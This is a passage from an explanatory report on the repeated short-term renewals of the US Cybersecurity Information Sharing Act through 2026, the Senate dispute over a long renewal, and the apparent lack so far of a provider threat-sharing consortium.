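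The Act has been on short renewals since its original term ran out on 30 September 2025. After a lapse, Congress extended it on 12 November through 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). On 3 February, President Trump signed another extension, which covered the lapse retroactively and ran until 30 September 2026 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a note by the law firm Wiley). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

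That was still the expiry date on 2 November, when *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported on the negotiations. The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will not support a long renewal without limits on government pressure over online speech, a dispute largely unrelated to rented servers.

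The uncertainty probably matters more for a new consortium than for existing groups. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged organizations that had not yet started. A company's lawyers would have good reason to hesitate before approving a system that takes years to build and relies on legal protection that may expire within weeks.

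### Whether a consortium has formed

Nobody appears to have announced such a consortium by December 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page describes the study but does not mention one, and in 2025 Kelly and Saade described the consortium as still to be established. Some companies may have begun the informal exchanges of the crawl phase without announcing them, since trust groups seldom publicize their work.

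Commerce has not finalized the rule, so joining a consortium would not exempt a provider from anything. Providers still have commercial reasons to cooperate, but those had led to little cooperation by 2023, when NSTAC's briefers said that many companies treated it as a side duty with few formal resources.
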